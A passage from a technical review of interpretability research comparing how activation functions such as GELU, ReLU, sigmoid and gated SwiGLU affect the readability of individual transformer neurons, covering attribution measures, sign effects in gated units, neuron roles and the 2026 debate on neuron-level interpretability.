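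LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x·eˣ).

The rest of the network would therefore behave identically if each neuron computed x·eˣ. This function still amplifies large inputs more than small ones, since its value at 4 is about 80 times its value at 1. But the LayerNorm can restore the strength of a weak signal spread over many neurons, and the researchers read the values before that step.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposition had returned in this way. They examined about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations included many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the idea that SoLU gives some features their own neurons and hides others in small activation values. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway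 between the two main models, so SoLU may not account for all of the improvement.

The group later became more pessimistic about the measure. In a note added after publication, they say that a neuron's strongest examples show only whether it has a single meaning when strongly active. They had hoped this would correlate with having a single meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to do well on the measure. They concluded that the measure was "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" aimed at giving each neuron one meaning. In later work they examined the full range of a neuron's activations instead.

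### Five versions of GPT-2 small

Oskin more directly compared models that all follow the GPT-2 small design and share the same training data and schedule, but whose feed-forward layers use GELU, ReLU, the logistic function (sigmoid), softplus or "set operators". A set-operator neuron computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B. Its output is A·B times one write vector plus A·(1 − B) times another, so the neuron can represent both "A and B" and "A but not B".

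For each prediction, Oskin asks which components produced it. A component is either a feed-forward neuron or one channel of an attention head, and the GELU model has 46,080 components. A neuron with activation value a and write vector c contributes a·(c·r) to the predicted token's score, where r is the direction in the final residual stream that raises that score. Contributions can be positive or negative, and their sum is the net score.

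The number of components that count as important depends on how we treat negative contributions. Suppose three components contribute 6, 3 and 1, another hundred contribute 0.5 each, and a further hundred −0.5 each. If we keep the signs, the total is 10, and the two largest contributions reach 90% of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 110, and reaching 90% of it takes 181 components.

Oskin uses the signed count and reports the ratio between the two counts as a sign of how much the contributions cancel. The other measures come from tracing inputs and removing components:

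- The full dependency graph starts from the components in the signed count. For each neuron among them, it adds the earlier components that supply 90% of the neuron's pre-activation, and it repeats this until there is nothing new to add.
- The required set is the shortest list of top contributors whose removal changes the predicted token.
- The sufficient set is the smallest set found that still produces the same token when every other component at that position is set to zero.

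| Median per prediction | GELU | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softplus | Set operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components reaching 90% of the net score | 53 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 36 |
| Unsigned count divided by signed count | 452 | 98 | 401 | 456 | 277 |
| Full dependency graph | 736 | 182 | 99 | 123 | 120 |
| Required set | 13 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sufficient set | 8 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 21 |

By most of these measures, a prediction depends on fewer components in the ReLU model than in the GELU model. In the first row, the number of components ranges from 45 to 107 across the GELU training runs and from 22 to 41 across the ReLU runs, so the ranges don't overlap.

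### Why ReLU contributions cancel less

The ratio of 98 for ReLU is so low mainly because the unsigned count is small. Reaching 90% of the unsigned total takes 3,133 components in the ReLU model (7% of the model) and 23,971 in the GELU model (52%). This is probably because a ReLU neuron that is off outputs exactly zero and adds nothing, while thousands of GELU neurons with slightly negative values each add a little.

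Softplus and sigmoid never output zero, and their ratios are close to GELU's. Since both functions always increase with their input, GELU's non-monotonic dip can't be the main cause of the cancellation.

The signed count has its own weakness, because it can shrink when cancellation increases. In the example above, changing the hundred negative contributions from −0.5 to −0.55 lowers the net score from 10 to 5, and a single component's contribution then exceeds 90% of that score. Something similar happened in one of the GELU training runs, where four attention channels wrote almost the same large vector at every position. In one set of tests, the signed count fell to one or two components, but it rose to 94 when Oskin removed the constant part of every component's output.

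Removing components is a better check. The median number of top contributors that had to be removed to change a prediction was 32 in the GELU model and eight in the ReLU model. Removing the same number of components at random rarely changed the prediction. These medians probably understate the difference between the models, because they leave out predictions that no such removal could change, which made up 27% of the GELU model's predictions and 14% of the ReLU model's.

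The full dependency graph is harder to interpret. If a neuron's incoming contributions add up to zero or less, 90% of the total has no clear meaning, so the usual way of selecting the neuron's sources doesn't work. This affects about a third of the neurons in the GELU graphs and more than half of those in the sigmoid graphs, so some of the gap between 736 and 99 may come from the procedure rather than the models.

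### Small sufficient sets in the GELU model

The order is reversed for the sufficient sets, which have eight components in the GELU model and 13 in the ReLU model. Random sets of the same size never reproduced the prediction in either model. The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient set, so both numbers are upper bounds, and a better search could change which model has the smaller set.

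The result also depends on what replaces the missing components. The main search replaced their outputs with zeros. A sigmoid neuron outputs ½ when its pre-activation is zero, so setting thousands of sigmoid neurons to zero removes a large constant that the rest of the network probably relies on. Oskin also ran a version of the search that replaced each layer's missing output with an estimate from a fixed linear map of the layer's input. In that version, the sigmoid model needed four components instead of 12, and the GELU model needed 18 instead of eight.

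Oskin doesn't report this second test for ReLU, so it is unclear whether the ReLU model needs more components to make a prediction or is only more sensitive to having the others set to zero.

Even when a small set of components is sufficient to produce the token, the model may also have other ways of producing it. When Oskin started the search in the GELU model from random components, the search usually found another set of about the same size. In about a fifth of these cases, the two sets had no components in common.

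### Reading inputs from weights

Oskin also tests whether a neuron's read vector reveals which tokens drive it:

1. For each candidate token, average the layer's input over many contexts that contain the token at a given position.
2. Take the dot product of each average with the neuron's read vector, and list the K tokens with the highest results.
3. In different contexts, substitute each token and measure the neuron's activation value. List the K tokens with the highest averages.
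4. Measure the overlap between the two lists and correct it for chance.

With 512 candidate tokens, the overlap for the GELU model falls from 59% at K = 8 to −9.5% at K = 256, which is worse than random guessing. Over the same range, it rises from 78% to 82% for sigmoid and from 80% to 82% for softplus. Even a perfect reading of the weights could not reach 100%, because the measured lists change when the contexts change. At K = 8, two measurements of the same neurons agree 72% of the time for GELU and 79% for sigmoid.

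GELU's dip explains most of the decline. About 60% of the GELU model's pre-activations lie below −0.75, where GELU reverses the order of its inputs, so a token with a pre-activation of −1 ranks below one with −2. Short lists remain fairly accurate because a neuron's strongest inputs usually lie on the increasing part of the curve.

To test this explanation, Oskin took the pre-activations of trained GELU models and applied different functions to them before averaging. The average pre-activation then correctly predicted the top eight tokens 67% of the time with GELU, 96% with softplus and 99% with sigmoid. The weights and inputs were identical, so this is strong evidence that GELU itself scrambles the order.

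Someone who wants only the few inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can mostly ignore the order of its values below zero, but a model can still use those values. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) took models with smooth activation functions and set only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons to zero. This sharply reduced the models' scores on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the group had little effect on grammar.

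### Does ReLU read best?

Whether ReLU neurons are the easiest to read depends on the method used to combine contexts in the measured list. One method averages the activation values, and the other ranks the tokens within each context and averages the ranks.

| Function | Average value, K = 8 | Average value, K = 32 | Average value, K = 128 | Average rank, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 60% | 44% | −12% | 34–38% |
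| ReLU | 51% | 39% | 14% | 76–80% |
| Sigmoid | 74% | 75% | 68% | 67–71% |

The first three columns use 256 candidate tokens and correct for chance. The last gives the range over training runs without that correction.

ReLU comes first by average rank, but it does worse than GELU on short lists by average value. A monotone function preserves the order of tokens within each context, but it can change their order by average value. For example, one token might give a pre-activation of 0.5 in each of four contexts, while another gives −2 in three and 4 in the fourth. The first has the higher average pre-activation, 0.5 against −0.5, and ranks higher in three of the four contexts. But after ReLU, the second token averages 1 and the first 0.5.

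Averages identify tokens that activate a neuron strongly, even if only in some contexts, while ranks identify tokens that activate it reliably, so neither method is clearly correct. However, the rank method favours functions that always increase, such as sigmoid, because they leave the ranks of the pre-activations unchanged. A high score with sigmoid is therefore partly due to the method.

ReLU looks no better than GELU under a third approach. Oskin described components by the tokens associated with their strongest upstream inputs, then checked whether at least one of these tokens activated the component. For components whose output favoured the predicted token, the descriptions succeeded 58% of the time in the GELU model and 59% in the ReLU model. Descriptions assembled from unrelated inputs succeeded 13% of the time in the GELU model and 20% in the ReLU model, so the margin over chance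 was smaller for ReLU (39 percentage points, against 45 for GELU).

These tests all measure whether a researcher can predict which tokens activate a neuron, not whether those tokens have anything in common. In both the GELU and the sigmoid models, only about 28% of a typical neuron's response came from tokens that formed a group with similar embeddings. The sigmoid neurons' weights gave a much more accurate list of the inputs that activate them than the GELU neurons' weights did, but the lists were no more coherent by this measure. The evaluators in the SoLU study judged whether a neuron's strongest examples shared a theme, but not whether its weights could predict those examples.

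### The cost in accuracy

The ReLU models are also worse language models. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is about 10% higher than the other models'. They correctly predict the final word of only 21% to 22% of passages in the LAMBADA test, compared with 25% to 27% for the GELU models. The softplus and sigmoid models perform about as well as the GELU models, although Oskin can't rule out a loss of about one percentage point on LAMBADA.

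Worse models can look more interpretable, as the failed GELU runs showed. One of those runs, with perplexity similar to the ReLU models', had an average-rank score of 49%, compared with 34% to 38% for the successful GELU runs. The ReLU models scored 76% to 80%, so their lower quality probably explains only part of their lead. Their neurons also respond to fewer tokens, which may make them easier to describe because a description has less to cover.

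Using ReLU usually harms performance less than this 10% increase in perplexity, which corresponds here to about 3% more training loss. *Training nGPT* (2026), a large-scale study of a transformer design with normalised vectors, reports that SwiGLU's advantage over squared ReLU grew with the size of the training run but reached only 1% of the loss. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested GELU, ReLU and SiLU inside a new kind of gated unit, keeping everything else the same. ReLU was slightly weaker than the other two, but its average accuracy was comparable to that of an ordinary SwiGLU model.

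Neither study measured interpretability, and both used different designs from Oskin's. Still, they suggest that Oskin's ReLU models had an unusually large disadvantage. Oskin reused the GELU model's training schedule, and a schedule tuned for ReLU might have reduced that disadvantage.

### Installing a new association

GELU has a clear advantage when a researcher wants to add a simple rule such as "after token A, predict token B". Oskin adds such a rule by rewriting one neuron that the model hardly uses. The neuron's new read vector is the layer's average input for A, measured relative to other tokens, and its new write vector is the direction that raises B's score.

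In the GELU model, a typical edit moved B from rank 578 to rank 1 after A. B's rank hardly changed elsewhere, from 778 to 782, and the model's loss on other text rose by only a quarter of a percent.

The same edit almost never worked in the other models. Oskin counted an edit as successful if B entered the top ten after A, did not become more likely elsewhere, and the edit raised loss by less than 10%. Two changes might fix this. A threshold keeps the neuron's activation low unless A is strongly present, and a correction changes the write vectors of other neurons to subtract the neuron's remaining constant output.

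| Function | No repair | Threshold | Correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 25% | 75% | 32% | 67% |
| ReLU | 1% | 8% | 16% | 36% |
| Sigmoid | 1% | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| Softplus | 0% | 1% | 9% | 27% |
| Set operators | 0% | 6% | 5% | 33% |

These percentages cover all the token pairs, layers and edit strengths that Oskin tried, including many poor choices, so they don't show how often a carefully tuned edit would work.

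Sigmoid and ReLU fail for different reasons. A sigmoid neuron outputs ½ at a pre-activation of zero, so it promotes B almost everywhere. A ReLU neuron can output zero, but in these models its output was only about a ninth as strong as a GELU neuron's. Making it strong enough to promote B also did more damage to the model's other predictions.

GELU's small negative values make its neurons harder to interpret, but they help it meet the success criterion. When the edited neuron's value is negative, it slightly lowers B's score, which the criterion allows. After the threshold, the neuron's average value away from A was −0.031 in the GELU model and 0.004 in the sigmoid model. The sigmoid value was closer to zero, but the criterion penalised it because it was positive. A criterion that penalised changes in either direction might therefore reduce GELU's lead.

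The task is also harder because the models have no biases. A bias would set a threshold with a single number, but Oskin had to build one from a direction in which the layer's input hardly varies. With the best settings, only a small difference between the models remained. Getting B into the top ten raised the loss by 0.0016 in the GELU model and 0.0020 in the sigmoid model.

GELU models did worse than sigmoid and softplus models on another kind of edit, in which Oskin tried to promote a token by adding its direction to the write vector of a neuron already in use. Across the strengths tested, the largest increase in the token's score was 3.3 to 3.9 in the GELU models and 6.3 to 9.3 in the sigmoid and softplus models. In the GELU models, stronger edits eventually did more damage without raising the score further. The comparison does not include ReLU.

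### A second change in the attention layers

These differences are hard to attribute to the activation function because the models' attention also differs. Only the GELU model has ordinary attention. In the ReLU, sigmoid and softplus models, Oskin also passed the attention heads' value vectors, which carry information from one token to another, through a sigmoid, and the set-operator model has a similar restriction.

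The paper says that its trained models differ only in their feed-forward neurons, but according to its description of the training, the ReLU, sigmoid, softplus and set-operator models also have squashed attention values. The paper says a later section will separate the effect of this attention change, but that section compares these four models with one another, which can't reveal the effect of a change they share. The list of trained models includes neither a GELU model with squashed attention values nor a ReLU model with ordinary ones. The appendices on training, failed methods and dependency graphs don't include the missing comparison either.

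Squashing the values greatly changes the result of at least one test. Oskin installed an association in an attention channel instead of a neuron, then compared the channel's output with and without the key token. The outputs differed by 0.44 in the GELU model, but by only 0.02 in the ReLU model, 0.04 with sigmoid and 0.07 with softplus. Oskin attributes the small differences to the squashed values, which stay close to ½ whatever the head attends to.

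Comparisons among the ReLU, sigmoid and softplus models are safer because all three have the same attention. Softplus performs about as well as GELU despite the squashing, so the squashing alone doesn't explain why ReLU loses accuracy. The experiment that applied different functions to the same GELU pre-activations also avoids the problem. But the fourfold difference between the GELU and ReLU dependency graphs could come from the change in activation function, the change in attention, or both.

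### ReLU with ordinary attention

Oskin also applied the measurements to twelve models trained by other people. Only OPT uses ReLU, and its smallest version has almost the same size and number of components as GPT-2 small, which uses GELU. Both have ordinary attention, but they differ in their training data and other details. The comparison therefore isn't a controlled experiment, but it helps to show which differences might depend on the squashed values.

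| Median per prediction | GELU, retrained | ReLU, retrained | GPT-2 (GELU) | OPT (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components reaching 90% of the net score | 53 | 32 | 81 | 31 |
| Unsigned count divided by signed count | 452 | 98 | 264 | 106 |
| Full dependency graph | 736 | 182 | 984 | 700 |
| Required set | 13 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Sufficient set | 8 | 13 | 6 | 16 |

The signed count, cancellation ratio and required set are very similar in the two ReLU models. The larger sufficient set also appears in OPT, so squashed attention values probably aren't its main cause. These four differences are therefore good candidates for real effects of ReLU.

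The exception is the full dependency graph, which is almost four times as large in OPT as in the retrained ReLU model and not much smaller than in GPT-2. This suggests that the squashed attention values, rather than ReLU, may account for much of the reduction from 736 to 182 components.

OPT also gives reason to doubt that ReLU by itself makes neurons selective. Oskin counted a neuron as selective if its response was concentrated on fewer tokens than the responses of 95% of random directions in the same layer. By this standard, 64% of neurons were selective in the retrained ReLU model and 38% in the retrained GELU model. But only 11% were selective in OPT, which uses ReLU, compared with 22% in GPT-2, which uses GELU. OPT's share was the lowest of all 18 models. Training data could explain some of this, but such a low share is hard to reconcile with a strong general effect of ReLU.

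Across the twelve models, the cancellation ratio varies fairly consistently with the activation function. It is 106 for OPT, 264 for GPT-2 and 321 for Gemma-3, which uses GELU in gated units. It ranges from 372 to 1,102 for the nine SiLU models, all of which are gated. However, larger models tend to have higher ratios, and gating lets neurons contribute with either sign, so SiLU may not be the cause of their higher ratios. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) studies a related effect, cancellation between adjacent layers of gated models, and identifies the neurons that produce it.

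Branching, the number of earlier components that supply 90% of a neuron's input, does not follow the activation function in the same way. Its median ranges from 16 to 119 across the twelve models. OPT has the lowest median, at 16, but GPT-2 (20), Gemma-3 1B (22) and Llama-3.2 1B (24) are close. The margins of error overlap between OPT and GPT-2, and between Gemma and Llama. Oskin concludes that nobody can infer a model's branching from its activation function unless the rest of the training is the same.

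## Do readings of single neurons carry over to gated units?

Readings of single neurons carry over to gated units if they account for the sign of the activation value. A gated neuron can add its write vector on some inputs and subtract it on others, so its highest activation values show only part of what it does. Many of the neuron types researchers found in ReLU and GELU models also occur in gated models, though not always in the same layers. In 2026, several researchers reported that most neurons in recent gated models are interpretable, but it isn't clear that gating is the reason.

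### Four combinations of signs

A SwiGLU neuron's activation value is SiLU(g)·u, where g comes from the gate vector and u from the linear input vector. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb is likely to come next, while its linear input vector and write vector both represent the word "review". The signs of g and u can combine in four ways:

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation value | Effect on "review" as the next word |
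|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (verb likely) | 3 (already favoured) | 1.76 | 5.28 | much more likely |
| 2 (verb likely) | −3 (already disfavoured) | 1.76 | −5.28 | much less likely |
| −1 (verb unlikely) | 3 (already favoured) | −0.27 | −0.81 | slightly less likely |
| −1 (verb unlikely) | −3 (already disfavoured) | −0.27 | 0.81 | slightly more likely |

When the gate is open (g is positive), the activation value has the same sign as u. When the gate is closed, the value has the opposite sign and is usually small. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so a closed gate can pass on at most 0.28 times u, which is still enough to matter if u is large.

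A list of the texts with the highest activation values would contain the first case and perhaps a few examples of the fourth. It would leave out both negative cases, one of which is as strong as the first. ReLU values are never negative, so a list for a ReLU neuron would not have this gap.

The half that the list shows is also arbitrary. Flipping the signs of the linear input vector and the write vector reverses the sign of every activation value but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Two training runs could therefore produce neurons that behave identically but have completely different lists.

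Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B for which the usual list of highest positive values would be misleading. Its values in their sample ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. The neuron promotes the word "when" if its value is negative, typically where the text calls for an expression of time, and makes "when" less likely if its value is positive. The positive values therefore show only the weaker and less informative half of its behaviour.

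### What happens if the sign is ignored

Oskin measured how often this matters. For each component that carries a prediction, Oskin listed the tokens its write vector promotes, then amplified the component and checked whether those tokens' scores rose more than the scores of tokens listed for other components.

| Model | Components with a negative value | Correct, sign ignored | Correct among negative components, sign ignored | Correct, sign included |
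|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (not gated) | 0% | 97% | none to test | 97% |
| Llama-3.2 1B (gated) | 48% | 52% | 4% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B (gated) | 47% | 57% | 11% | 97% |

Nearly half of the important components in the two gated models have negative values. Amplifying one of these subtracts more of its write vector, which lowers the scores of the listed tokens. The table's percentages imply that components with positive values passed the test at least 96% of the time, so almost all of the failures come from ignoring the sign.

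The problem sometimes occurs in ungated models too. In Oskin's retrained GELU model, 4% of these components had negative values, and ignoring the sign gave the wrong answer for all of them. But a researcher working on GPT-2 could ignore the sign and hardly notice the errors.

Adding the sign completely repaired this reading, so a gated neuron's write vector can still show what the neuron does, provided it is combined with the sign on the input in question. The test covers two small gated models, but the reason for the failure applies to any gated unit.

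### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

A neuron's weights also show how its output relates to its input. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the cosine similarity between the write vector and each of the two read vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Gerstner and Schütze count two vectors as clearly related if their cosine is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

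| Class | Write vector and linear input vector | Write vector and gate vector | What the neuron does when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | related | adds more of what it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated | strengthens one direction if the gate detects another |
| Depletion | opposite | related | removes some of what it detects |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens one direction if the gate detects another |
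| Proportional change | unrelated | related | changes the gate's direction by an amount that depends on u |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction that it doesn't read |

The sign of the cosine with the gate vector carries no information by itself, so it is left out. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines very close to 0, so a cosine of 0.5 is unlikely to arise by chance.

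In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write a direction that they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. The proportion of all neurons that write a direction they also read varies between gated models, and in OLMo-7B it is 45%. But in all twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, write vectors tend to resemble the linear input vectors in early and middle layers and to oppose them in the last layers.

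A neuron's two read vectors are usually close to perpendicular, but Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons that use both to detect a single concept. In two dimensions, suppose the gate vector is (1, 0), the linear input vector is (0, 1) and the concept lies along (1, 1). The read vectors are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. The neuron has a strong positive value only if both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. If both read vectors were (1, 0), it would respond to half the plane.

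The angle between the read vectors also determines which of the four sign cases can occur. If the vectors point in the same direction, u is a positive multiple of g, so the activation value is a positive multiple of g²·σ(g), which is never negative. Such a neuron behaves like one with a smoothed squared ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze found that few neurons are close to this case, so most gated neurons can have strong values of either sign.

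A neuron can also affect the output when its gate is closed. In one OLMo-7B neuron, the write and gate vectors point away from the word "again", while the linear input vector points towards it. On a word such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, g is slightly negative and u is positive. The activation is therefore negative, so the neuron subtracts its write vector, which makes "again" more likely. With a ReLU gate, the activation would be zero. This is only one neuron, and the case studies cover neurons from the last few layers that the researchers expected to be interpretable. But the example fits Kong and colleagues' finding that small negative pre-activations can be important for grammar.

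### Neuron roles from GPT-2

The most detailed catalogue of neurons in an ungated model is in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Only 1% to 5% of neurons met the threshold for activating on the same inputs in every copy. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons did.

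If most neurons have no close match when only the random seed changes, we can't expect individual neurons to have one after a switch from GELU to SwiGLU. It makes more sense to ask whether the same kinds of neurons appear in both models.

Gurnee and colleagues found several kinds of neurons by looking at what activates them, such as a particular word, the previous token, a part of speech or a topic. They also defined roles by what neurons write:

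- Prediction neurons make a related set of tokens more likely, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.
- Suppression neurons make such a set less likely.
- Partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest.
- Entropy neurons barely change the order of the tokens but make the whole prediction more or less certain.
- Attention deactivation neurons make an attention head look at the first token of the text, which in effect turns the head off.

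Gerstner and Schütze applied these definitions to OLMo-7B, which uses SwiGLU, and found neurons in every role: 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons, 1,000 partition neurons, two entropy neurons and four attention deactivation neurons not already counted as partition neurons. As in GPT-2, prediction and suppression neurons were mostly in the final layers. The counts are not very informative because they depend on the thresholds, and Gerstner and Schütze set the one for partition neurons to get exactly 1,000. Together, the roles cover less than 1% of the model's neurons.

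The distinction between prediction and suppression neurons does not carry over well. In GPT-2 the write vector is enough to tell them apart, because strong activations are positive. A gated neuron can do both, like the one that promotes "when" with a negative activation and suppresses it with a positive one. Gerstner and Schütze had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its read vectors, and they call this guess "not very trustworthy". The angle gives hardly any information about the sign for the many neurons whose read vectors are nearly perpendicular.

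Depletion neurons, whose write vector opposes their read vector, also occur in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues found them mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, but in the twelve gated models they are mostly in later layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models have a quite different internal structure from older models with GELU or ReLU. The pattern is consistent across the gated models, but gating may not be its cause, since these models also differ from GPT-2 in size, training data and other parts of their design.

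### Are feed-forward layers key-value memories?

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. In their account, each neuron's read vector is a key that responds to a pattern in the text, and its write vector is a value that favours certain next tokens. They later described the layers as building a prediction by promoting concepts. This view is still common, but findings in ungated models had complicated it before researchers studied gated ones.

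Neurons also remove information, which complicates readings of them. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, all with ReLU. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that detect a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word. A detector for "weather", for example, promotes continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions" but pushes the residual stream away from "weather". More than 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. Earlier researchers missed this because they looked only at the tokens that a write vector promotes most. Gurnee and colleagues also found suppression in the last layers of GPT-2, and revised Geva's description to say that late layers both promote and suppress concepts.

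Some neurons respond to position rather than to a pattern in the text. In the smallest OPT model, which uses ReLU, ten neurons in the second layer are active only at certain positions, and together they cover every position. Gurnee and colleagues used the same method on GPT-2, which uses GELU, and also found position neurons, mostly in the first three layers, so this finding survived the change of activation function. Entropy neurons are an exception on the output side of the key-value memory view, because their write vectors hardly favour any tokens.

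A gated neuron has two keys, and their product determines how much of the value the layer adds and with which sign. In the example with "review", the same stored value makes the word more likely on some inputs and less likely on others. "Key" and "value" are still reasonable names for the weights, but the claim that each memory promotes one set of tokens is no longer accurate.

Geva's group has since started to divide neurons into smaller parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents a method that uses only the weights, without running the model. It relies on the observation that a neuron with one coherent concept strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, and it searches for directions with this property within a neuron's weights. The method assumes that a neuron's vectors can contain several concepts, so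 the original unit of one key and one value may be too coarse even before gating is considered.

### Dead neurons

Voita and colleagues also found that many neurons in OPT never activate. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and counted a neuron as dead if its value was zero on every token. In the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead in some layers, all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons. They suggest that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, such as single words, so a large model has more neurons there than it needs. Some of the neurons could also respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

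This definition doesn't apply directly to GELU or SwiGLU. Their values are almost never exactly zero, so no neurons would count as dead. A researcher has to choose a cut-off for "practically zero", and the result depends on that choice. A GELU neuron whose pre-activation is always below −4 is effectively dead, because it never contributes more than about 0.0001 times its write vector. A gated neuron can be effectively dead because its gate stays closed or because u is always close to zero.

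There is reason to expect more dead neurons with ReLU. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron that is off on every training example gets no signal that could turn it back on. But Oskin's retrained models suggest that ReLU alone is not enough to produce OPT's numbers. In three ReLU models, 0.9%, 4.7% and 10.2% of neurons responded to nothing. In the sigmoid models, 0.2% to 4.1% did, which overlaps with the ReLU range even though a sigmoid never outputs zero. Oskin's models are about the size of the smallest OPT model, so they don't show what ReLU does in a model hundreds of times larger.

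It seems safest to treat the 70% as a finding about large OPT models, although the exact zeros that made it easy to measure come from ReLU.

### The 2026 debate about neurons

For several years, many researchers considered single neurons too muddled to study and preferred sparse autoencoders, which learn directions that combine many neurons. That consensus weakened in 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with these learned directions. Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the boldest claims.

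In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of one neuron, so the positive and negative values of a gated neuron count separately.

Counting each pole separately makes sense for gated models, but it gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons would. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have a single main job in about 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still differ. Each pole also combines an open-gate case with a closed-gate case. Cammarata describes the percentage as a rough guide and warns that it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

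The contrast with earlier results is still large. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost no neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. In the essay's opening summary, Cammarata attributes this to architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, but doesn't name them, so the summary is not evidence that the activation function in particular made the difference. The original network used ReLU and its late layers were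 still hard to interpret, so ReLU does not guarantee readable neurons.

A companion paper followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested them:

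- A judge model used the descriptions to tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy.
- Simulated activations based on the descriptions restored 73% of the damage from removing a neuron, as a share of what could be restored.
- Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Most of a neuron's influence came from values above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the negative extreme matters as well as the positive one. This agrees with Oskin's results. Tigges and colleagues also report restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, in which both g and u are negative. These belong to the weak fourth case in the table of signs, so a rule that keeps only the strongest values would tend to discard them. If they help with reasoning, an activation's size is not always a good guide to its importance.

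A 2.9% rise in the loss may also be larger than it sounds. It is about as large as the gap between Oskin's ReLU and GELU models, and nearly three times SwiGLU's largest advantage over squared ReLU in the nGPT study. The descriptions are also tested mainly on strong activations, the same restriction that later made Elhage and colleagues doubt their SoLU results. The removal experiment at least partly addresses this concern, since the weak activations contribute fairly little to the model's predictions.

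### What a neuron contributes at one moment

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream on a given input. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a password-cracking tool and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is John the Ripper and the author is John, so it looks polysemantic only if we ignore what it writes. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. The gate is open only when the neuron's value is negative, so the neuron adds "John" by subtracting its write vector. A method would therefore have found the wrong texts if it looked at the highest values,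 and the wrong tokens if it ignored the sign.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could add one concept in one prediction and subtract an unrelated one in another without ever contributing two at once. It could also respond to many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The result therefore shows that a neuron's effect on a particular prediction is usually simple to describe, which is often what a researcher needs, but it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning.

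Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong generally required changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represented related concepts. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested single neurons as practical tools. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

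### A test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model, which prompted a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it kept only the strongest activations and measured how many were needed to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed for each token went up:

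| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
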